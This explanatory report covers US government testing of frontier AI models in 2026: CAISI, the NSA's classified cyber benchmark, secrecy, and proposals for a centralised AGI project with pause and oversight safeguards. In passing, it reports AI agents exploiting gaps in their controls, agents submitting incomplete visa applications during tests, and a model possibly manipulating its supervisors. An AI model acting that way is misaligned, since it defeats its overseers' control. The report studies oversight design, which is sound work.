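The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, NIST, tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in 2024. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, CNN, 2026).

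CAISI can test a model before release and keep studying it afterwards. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that companies supply versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do when it isn't refusing requests. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so a civilian office could already run secret tests.

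The office was small for this job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI lacked the staff and computing power of the companies it was testing. It also lacked steady leadership. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

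CAISI published some of its work, including reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It also evaluated foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, which places technical specialists in federal jobs. The reports stopped some time before August 2026, and members of Congress began asking why.

### From Mythos to the June order

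In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it described as "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity, and let only selected organisations use it. Banks, utilities and governments worried that similar tools would soon reach criminals. The Trump administration had until then opposed most regulation of AI, but its officials began to consider testing models before release.

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan that would have required the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. The White House also considered compulsory vetting of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Officials also discussed having the intelligence agencies assess models first.

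The White House shelved a draft order in May. Horizon notes that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, reportedly intervened to delay it. The version Trump signed on 2 June did not include compulsory vetting or the Pentagon test for models used by governments. Both were ideas circulating that spring, so their absence does not necessarily show what Sacks objected to in the draft. The intelligence agencies kept a role, but companies could choose whether to cooperate.

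The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 covers the testing of models, and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process with these steps:

1. Three departments build and maintain a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They are the Treasury, the Pentagon through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.
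2. They use it to find the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer that is still building a model can ask the government whether it qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

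Section 3 does not authorise the government to require a licence or permission before a company releases a model, and every step is voluntary for the developer.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though some press accounts describe them as coming before public release. A company that planned to give banks and hospitals two months of early access might therefore hand the model to the government three months before ordinary customers got it.

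The wording is less clear about whether the NSA director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or does both. Horizon reads it as giving him the power to designate individual models. On any of these readings, the decision is his, and NIST is not among the offices he must consult.

The bar on licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3, and leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. Within weeks of the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to Horizon. A company that sells to the government might also hesitate to refuse a voluntary test, having just seen the Pentagon try to cut off Anthropic.

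### Who gained influence in the drafting

Horizon based its account of the drafting mainly on press reports and warned that power in the White House is informal and can shift quickly. The table combines that account with the text of the order.

| Office | Part in the drafting | Role under section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | Led much of it | Consulted on the process and on the NSA director's determination |
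| White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles | Reportedly pushed for a voluntary scheme | Consulted through the National Cyber Director |
| Treasury | Its secretary, Scott Bessent, had pressed for faster action on AI risks | Joint lead |
| NSA | Not reported | Joint lead; its director decides what counts as covered |
| CISA | Not reported | Joint lead; consulted on the determination |
| NIST, including CAISI | Not reported | Consulted on the process only |
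| Cyber staff of the National Security Council | Not central | None |

The Treasury's rise was the most surprising, because it had not been a major leader on AI policy before Mythos. Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. Under another part of the order, he also gained a clearinghouse that will look for software flaws and coordinate repairs.

NIST lost the most, because it had the government's existing agreements with the companies and two years of experience with them, but received only an advisory role. The NSA was likely to do most of the technical work, although the order implied that it would lead as an equal partner with CISA and the Treasury. CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, and the Treasury was new to the subject.

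### The case for the NSA

Trump's order does not explain why he chose the NSA, but the practical reasons are clear. Horizon says the agency has one of the deepest pools of cyber talent in government. Its staff already have security clearances, so they can base tests on real attacks by foreign governments and on unfixed software flaws. A civilian tester that published such a test would give criminals a list of targets.

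Secrecy also protects the test. If developers know the questions, a model can learn the answers during training, and a high score is then little evidence of the model's skill. A foreign government that knew the questions could also tune its own models to look weaker than they are.

The NSA had also worked with AI companies. Its AI Security Center, part of an office that works with defence contractors and other firms, helps to protect AI systems from attack and has worked with CAISI on evaluations. In his June memorandum on national security AI, Trump told the centre to help willing companies defend themselves against theft of their models, including by distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on the original model's answers. The centre might run mock attacks on a company, help to vet its staff or make its data centres harder to enter.

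Most of these arguments support keeping test questions secret and using skilled testers, but not necessarily putting an intelligence agency in charge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI (known as CAISSI by the time the test came out). It has 600 questions about procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale kept the questions private so that models could not be trained on them, but announced the results for about 30 models. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. They also answered most questions even when they recognised that the information could be misused.

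DualChem shows that testers can hide the questions and still publish scores, without classifying anything. This is easier with chemistry questions than with a live attack on software with unfixed flaws, where even a detailed description of the test might help an attacker. The NSA therefore has a much stronger claim to run the tests that involve such attacks.

### The case for a civilian body

OpenAI and others in the industry argued publicly that a civilian agency should be in charge of evaluation, according to Horizon. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That request goes against a company's interest in having a poorly funded tester, which is less likely to find embarrassing faults. A company also has good reason to be careful about giving an unreleased model to a spy agency.

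The NSA attacks computers as well as defending them. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. If a new model finds a flaw in a popular phone, the model's developer and the phone's owners will want the flaw fixed. The NSA might prefer to keep it secret and use it to spy on a foreign official, so the agency testing the model would have a reason to delay the repair.

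Before Trump signed the order, one unnamed US official said that the government wanted intelligence agencies to be able to "study and exploit" new models before Russia and China knew about them, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a news story reposted on a blog. This is one person's account, and the final order does not mention the goal. But the NSA was already using frontier models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that some NSA offices had lost access to one because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

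The order does make the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and use, so an agreement could forbid the NSA from using a test copy for spying or attacks. Any such rule would be in documents that the government has not published.

An intelligence agency may also be a poor judge of harms outside its field. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The June order's benchmark covers only cyber capability. CAISI has a broader remit that includes biology, but it has far too little money to carry it out.

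Foreign governments and customers could also find it hard to trust the NSA's tests, because they would not see the evidence and the agency spies on many of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept claims about AI on faith in institutions alone. Other researchers could compare a published score with their own results, though this would not settle every doubt.

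Civilian status doesn't guarantee independence. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared that political appointees could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House could stop even a fully civilian centre's reports, so the case for a civilian tester also requires some protection for its right to publish.

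### What the British institute can show

The UK AI Security Institute is the closest comparison. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and also works with British security agencies. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $80 million a year. Like CAISI, it depends on companies agreeing to give it early access to their models.

In late 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institutes compared each model with earlier ones on the same kinds of task, including hacking exercises, and warned that the results were preliminary. The British institute has continued to publish evaluations in 2026. It also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so researchers can repeat an evaluation when the questions are public.

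Readers of the institute's published evaluations can check whether a new model did better than the last one, whether its safeguards were switched on, and whether a company's claims are consistent with an outside test. They can't inspect test questions the institute holds back, or learn what it omitted because a company or security agency objected.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers have often checked only whether an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps without supervision) reached the right result. An agent might book the correct flight but make a serious mistake on the way. Scores in a public report are therefore much more informative if the report describes how testers examined the steps. Testers may also have checked only the results for a secret report, and nobody outside would know.

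The British example weakens the claim that security testing has to be entirely secret, but it doesn't show that the British institute could do the NSA's job, because its public reports don't necessarily draw on the most sensitive knowledge of foreign hacking. The NSA could also run classified tests while a civilian body runs its own and publishes what it can.

### The secret framework

The NSA was also preparing to use commercial models on its own top-secret networks. In an internal email, Rudd announced a task force across the NSA and Cyber Command to study how to deploy them safely. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relies on a Politico report, a Cyber Command officer leads the task force and the AI Security Center supplies most of the expertise. Horizon was already describing the effort in June.

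The same centre was therefore advising on how the military could use these models, helping companies protect them, and helping CAISI evaluate them. What staff learn in each job helps with the others. But testers may find it harder to call a model dangerous when colleagues are waiting to use it. Lieutenant General Charles Moore, a former deputy head of Cyber Command, said the task force was necessary because AI tools were becoming essential for attack and defence.

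By 3 August the White House had announced that the voluntary framework had met its deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day officials discussed the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

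Only the companies taking part would see the details, according to an article republished as AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Smaller developers could not prepare for rules that their larger rivals had read, which put them at a disadvantage, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that they were unhappy about it. People familiar with the matter told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that there was confusion even inside the large companies about which types of model the government would review.

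*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". The administration's defenders argued that a young technology needs flexible rules. A columnist at Semafor took up the critics' comparison with medicines and cars, which no government approves by secret methods. He thought officials had less to hide than the critics feared, because they had not yet worked out how to test the models. If he was right, publishing a rough draft of the tests might have helped, since outside researchers could have pointed out its faults.

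One rule did become public in August. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the White House told developers it would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. This leaves a large gap, because a company can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers if someone finds a danger after release, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Early testing is therefore arguably more valuable for open-weight models. The White House may have excluded them because it is hard to protect a model that its developer plans to give to everyone within weeks.

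On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to their developers. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that Kosiba did not name the companies taking part. Kosiba also did not confirm that any company had given the NSA an unreleased model, or that the early-access scheme was fully running.

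The order's testing scheme concerns the small group of models that pass the cyber threshold. Kosiba's request went further, but he was talking about buying and using AI as well as testing it. The access he wanted could mean an ordinary online service, a copy on a government network or a trial on classified systems. He promised that a person would always check the models' output for compliance with the law. The agency made similar promises about its surveillance after 2001, when its staff followed a presidential order whose legal basis they had not read.

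### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy on AI. His administration had just renamed AI "super intelligence" in official documents. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the three vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants.

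None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. But the group's remit extends well beyond hacking to biological threats, the water supply, finance, farming, transport and civil liberties. It can also consider whether companies should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. A group run entirely by intelligence officials might have ignored many of these subjects.

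The task force has 120 days to report to the president. The White House formally established it for that period at the group's first meeting on 15 October, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The deadline would be in mid-February 2027 counting from that meeting, or 1 February counting from Trump's announcement.

At the meeting, members set up three committees. Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson one on law enforcement. Michael leads the third, which will design a system for AI companies to report hacks and other incidents to the government. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, which may now have to report its worst failures through a system he designed. This could make the company less candid, although a legal duty to report would make it harder to withhold information.

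Clayton said on 17 October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He was considering compulsory reports after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton may also let companies create their own body to set safety standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

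The administration also relied on an agreement that six companies had signed with Trump on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and review by a board committee. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the agreement as a lighter approach than the June testing scheme. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and aimed to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

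Private audits could reduce the need for government tests or duplicate them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that this made the government testers' mission unclear. The audits would also be less independent if a company can choose its auditor and limit what the auditor sees. Dean Ball, who advised Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on it, had called in May for Congress to require outside audits. Buchanan also advises Anthropic.

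### Public guidance and secret findings

The civilian centre continued under a new name, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October. The NSA's AI Security Center also changed its name. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules without being instructed to, which shows that the NSA can help write public safety advice when it chooses to. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies advise companies to assume agents will often find and exploit gaps in their controls.

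On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means the help a model gives a person beyond what they could already do. In July, NIST had also launched a new evaluation platform with its own data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Two weeks before the November draft, the Associated Press had reported that the centre no longer published its research. That report is compatible with the request for comments if the centre still explains how to test models but no longer publishes what it finds in particular ones.

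On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American AI companies had recently made discoveries that affected the security of some encryption in use. Their statement did not identify the affected encryption, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They had examined the discoveries with the companies and concluded that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

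Naming the weak systems could have invited attacks before anyone repaired them. But a bank reading the statement could not tell whether its encryption was affected, and outside mathematicians could not check the reassurance. The NSA also breaks codes, so it might benefit if foreign users kept using a weak system. There is no evidence that this influenced the statement. NIST, which sets the government's civilian encryption standards, was not among the statement's three signatories.

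### Which parts became secret

| | Before June 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | CAISI could withhold them or test in classified settings | Classified for the cyber benchmark |
| Threshold for special handling | No official threshold | Not published |
| Terms of early access | Separate agreements between CAISI and each company | A framework that participating companies can see |
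| Results | CAISI published some reports | The government may share assessments with developers; CAISI had stopped its public reports |
| Decision that a model is covered | Did not exist | The NSA director's; none announced |
| Decision to release a model | The company's | The company's |

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the tests themselves, especially those built from real attacks. Officials could still publish the types of task and how often they update the benchmark, so that experts could judge whether it was up to date.

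The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Developers who knew it might train a model to score just below it, but they would gain little, since they can already avoid the scheme by declining to take part. Foreign governments might learn what level of skill worries the NSA, though a general description need not reveal much. Publishing the threshold would also tell smaller companies when to ask for a review.

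Secrecy about results harms the public more. A company could announce that the government had tested its model, and customers would not know whether the NSA had found nothing or a serious danger that the company chose to accept. If the score is classified, the company could not publish it. A short public summary after release would help. It would state the type of risk, whether testers had enough time and whether the company fixed the main faults.

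The choice of trusted partners also affects outsiders directly. Hospitals that get a powerful model early can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals have the same tool, while the rest must wait. The order mentions strengthening critical infrastructure but gives no criteria for choosing between hospitals or competing security firms. Publishing the criteria, or the list of partners once the model was on sale, would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer.

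Trump has been open about the scheme's existence, and the order identifies the officials responsible. Members of the congressional committees that oversee the NSA can ask about it. But the public cannot tell whether the NSA director has designated any model, whether a developer refused access, or whether the agency used its full 30 days. Without at least that information, the public cannot distinguish a model the NSA studied closely from one it never saw.

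## Proposals for a central government AI project, secret or public

Under the June 2026 testing scheme, companies still build the models and decide when to release them. Some researchers and advisers have suggested that the US government should instead gather the most advanced AI work into one national project, as it did with work on the atomic bomb in the 1940s. The United States has announced no such project, but anyone designing one has to decide who would run it, who could join it and who could stop it.

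These proposals usually aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its definition varies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, used the term for systems at least as good as people in every kind of thinking, according to MeriTalk. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines it as a system as good as the best human in each intellectual job. A system that matched an average chemist and an average lawyer might meet a loose reading of the first definition but would fail the second. If Congress gave officials special powers that took effect once someone built AGI, they could argue for months about whether that had happened.

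### Three designs

In the first of its 32 recommendations, made on 19 November 2024, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies national priority. The recommendation does not specify which parts would be secret or who could halt the work. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February and noted strong support in both parties for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI.

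Harris and Harris (2025) give a much fuller plan in *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and data centre builders. They write mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every task.

The Energy Department would supervise the project that Harris and Harris propose, with support from the NSA, the CIA and others. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research day to day, so companies would do much of it in partnership with the government. The project would also include operations to slow China's AI work from its start. It would keep these operations secret, along with its models' weights and security arrangements. Harris and Harris blacked out several passages in the public version of their report.

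They would not try to hide that the project existed. Everyone they asked agreed that its electricity use would give it away.

Harris and Harris expected the project to cost more than the $300 billion that large cloud companies were due to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Investors would fund the development of more capable models and profit from those that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling the models, preferably with "no-year" money that does not expire. Harris and Harris admitted that Congress gives up some of its power over the budget when it grants such money. Because it would also have investors' money, the project might continue long after Congress lost confidence in it.

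The proposal would let the project halt after a serious security breach, if superintelligence looks too hard to control, or if oversight is about to fail. It does not specify how many people would have to agree to a halt.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the government could reduce the danger if it centralised AI, without taking a position on whether it should. Her priorities are to keep assessing how hard it is to make powerful AI do what people intend, to stay able to abandon the race, and to plan for what happens after AGI exists. She then proposes seven safety features.

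| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability |
| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can stop a training run; longer stops need more senior approval |
| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts approve or refuse major steps, with legal authority from Congress |
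| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Staff track rivals and prepare for crises such as theft of a model or a power grab inside the project |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty on AI |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do when they carry out research |

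An engineer who thought a model in training was trying to manipulate its supervisors would tell a designated colleague, who would stop the run. The project would keep this colleague away from the model so that it could not persuade him. Within an hour, the engineer would send her reasons to the compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, they would alert the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether training could resume. The president could also order a halt, but only through the designated colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection.

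Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line. She accepts the risk that a spy or saboteur could pull it too, because a dangerous model might act before a committee could meet.

The board would also vote at four kinds of checkpoint: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model inside the project, and before the model gains access to more systems. Each time, the engineers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and win more than a simple majority of the board's votes. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be needed. The board would therefore find it hardest to order a pause when the project was close to success and a rival seemed close behind.

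### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Hastings-Woodhouse finds a precedent for civilian oversight in the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on atomic energy in 1945. Four physicists advised the committee but were not full members, and nobody had to follow their recommendations. Other Manhattan Project scientists opposed using the bomb against Japan without warning in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition.

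The committee also had lawyers draft a bill for the post-war period, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. The May–Johnson bill would have put a part-time commission over a powerful administrator, allowed military officers to hold the top posts, and set long prison terms for breaking the secrecy rules. The House Military Affairs Committee at first held one day of hearings on it. Many Manhattan Project scientists came to Washington to lobby against the bill, though J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, supported it.

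In December Senator Brien McMahon offered a rival bill with a full-time civilian commission and a strong commitment to sharing basic science. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic information. Senators then gave the military a formal liaison committee and rewrote the section on "dissemination" of information as one on "control". Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

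Congress took atomic energy away from the Army and made much of the subject secret by law. Five civilian commissioners took over the plants and laboratories in January 1947. The act created "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Such information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, without an official having to classify it.

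Today's classification order, unlike the atomic rule, covers a company's research only when the government acquires ownership or control of it. The government tested how far the atomic rule extends in 1979, when it got a court order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had never held a clearance. Other publications then printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

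A restricted-data law for AI would be much harder to enforce than the 1946 law for nuclear weapons. At that time, most of the people who knew how to make a bomb had worked on government projects. Today's AI methods are described in published papers and known to thousands of company employees, many of them outside the United States.

Secrecy also affected how Congress wrote the 1946 law. The act ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had signed a secret agreement in 1943 to work together, and McMahon reportedly later told Churchill that he would have written the law differently if he had known about the agreement.

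### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

The new commission had a General Advisory Committee of nine scientists and engineers, with Oppenheimer as chairman. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and some American officials and physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. When the committee met that October, all eight members present advised against the programme.

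Six of the committee's members thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil and suggested inviting other countries to promise not to build one either. The committee thought an intense effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, so its members' opposition was not based only on doubts that the bomb would work.

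The commissioners also voted three to two against the programme, but Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. The public could hardly follow the argument because the experts' reasoning was classified. That spring the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue containing the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the bomb.

These advisers were cautious professionals inside a secret programme. They sent written objections to the people entitled to hear them, and were overruled within about three months. They may have misjudged the Soviet Union. It tested a hydrogen device in 1953, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness.

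In December 1953, four years after Oppenheimer advised against the hydrogen bomb, the commission suspended his clearance. Its charges included his opposition to the bomb and his past ties to Communists. A three-member panel heard the case behind closed doors in April and May 1954. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave when the panel discussed secrets, and the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's calls with his lawyers. The physicist Edward Teller, who had pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

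The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. On 29 June the commission agreed, four to one. Its majority opinion relied on his character and associations rather than his advice about the bomb. He had lied to security officers during the war, so the case against him had some basis. But his consulting contract was due to expire the next day, and the commission could have kept secrets from him by letting it lapse. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

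Civilians ran the commission that did this, so putting a civilian agency in charge of an AI project would not by itself protect people who advised caution. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have binding powers, which Oppenheimer's committee lacked, but it would cover only technical safety. The committee's main objections to the hydrogen bomb were moral and strategic, and would have fallen outside her board's remit.

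The board's members would also need security clearances. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts and employment tribunals have rarely examined the merits of decisions to revoke a clearance. An administration that could not overrule the board might therefore force out a stubborn member by revoking their clearance, unless Congress protected members' access by law.

### Apollo and the Genesis Mission

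In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the first head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, prefer the Apollo programme to the Manhattan Project as a model. They point out that the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one product, whereas Apollo was public and civilian, and its inventions had many uses. They expect AI to be useful in most of the economy, so they think the country that uses it most widely will gain more than the one that invents it first.

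They estimate that each programme used about 0.4% of the country's annual output, or $100 billion in today's terms. That share is closer to spending in the most expensive years than to the average. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over roughly five years, in an economy that produced a little over $200 billion a year, so it averaged about 0.2% of annual output. Even $100 billion would be a third of what Harris and Harris expected cloud companies to spend in 2025. An Apollo-sized budget would therefore pay for a large public programme, but it probably wouldn't give the government control of the industry.

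Chessen and Martell would spend the money on education, help for small businesses that want to use AI, safety research, shared data, energy, and research into methods that companies neglect. They also want diplomacy with China to avoid a military race. Their plan is not completely open, because they expect the government to help protect the most expensive models from theft. They do not explain who could stop a dangerous experiment.

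Apollo's record on openness was mixed. Because the programme was public, NASA could not hide the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. Congress held hearings, engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and no crew flew for more than 20 months. But senators learned only after the fire that NASA had not told them about a harsh 1965 internal review of the spacecraft's builder.

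The closest current programme to a central government AI project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the department's national laboratories to use AI on scientific problems, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website. In his order, Trump compared the mission's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project, but he announced it publicly. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) claims that leading AI developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to it.

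The mission applies AI to science, whereas a central AGI project would try to build the most powerful AI. The mission still shows that the department responsible for nuclear weapons can run a large AI programme in public. The order also requires the computing platform to follow classification rules, so parts of the mission can be secret even though the mission itself is public.

The rules in the AI Futures Project essay could apply to a government project, though the essay does not propose one.

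| Design | Who would run it | Who would be admitted | Who could stop it | What would be secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commission | Government, through contracts with companies | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harris and Harris | Energy Department supervises; companies do much of the work | Vetted staff, plus overseers who can question researchers directly | Left open | Weights, security, operations against rivals |
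| Hastings-Woodhouse | Government | Staff, contractors, the board and auditors | Technical staff for a short time; the president; the board | No full list; data centres cut off from outside networks |
| Chessen and Martell | A civilian federal programme | Universities, businesses, states and the public | Not stated | Little beyond protection of models |
| AI Futures Project | Companies, under public reporting rules | At least 10,000 outside researchers, through monitored access | The same leaders, under more public scrutiny | Weights |

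### What secrecy would protect

The best reason for secrecy is the risk of theft. A model's weights fit into a very large file, which someone with unrestricted access could easily copy. Anyone with the copy and enough computers could run the model without paying for the research or the training. By contrast, when spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union enough detail in the 1940s to copy an American design for its first bomb, Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium.

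According to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025), a central project would need sealed buildings, guards, computers with no outside connection, and constant monitoring of its own people to protect it from the most capable spying organisations. These organisations have more than 1,000 staff, who can break into networks, recruit insiders, tamper with equipment in transit and read a building's electrical emissions.

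This would make hiring difficult. A background check can take months or years, and by some counts nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Some researchers might refuse to live in a remote town when a company would pay them to stay in San Francisco. But Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told Tschirhart and Stockton that most staff would not need to work under such conditions, because most of the work doesn't require direct access to the full weights. Strict secrecy could therefore be limited to a small group.

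Secrecy is less effective at protecting a project from sabotage. Harris and Harris report that a $20,000 attack could shut down a data centre worth billions for six months, and that preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Hiding the weakness makes sense until someone fixes it. After that, the repair protects the building, and an enemy can find the site anyway. Many of Harris and Harris's claims rest on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't easily check them.

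Secrecy might also reduce the pressure on rivals to race, since a government that doesn't know about an American project won't speed up its own in response. This works only if the project stays secret, and its electricity use would reveal the site. AI Futures Project expects that a company could hide AGI for months. That is possible even if the site is known, because satellite images can show a data centre but not how capable the model inside is. A rival that knew about the site but not the results might assume the worst and race harder.

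The essay's author once thought announcing breakthroughs would make rivals speed up, but now believes they are already going almost as fast as they can. If so, secrecy would do little to slow the race. The author also expects China to learn of a breakthrough through spying, whether or not the American public knows about it.

### Too few people to find the errors

If the project were secret, only a few dozen people might have the job of deciding whether a new AGI was safe. AI Futures Project thinks a similarly small group, made up of company leaders and a few executive branch officials, would read their reports and choose which warnings to take seriously. This second group would hesitate to consult outsiders because any of them might leak.

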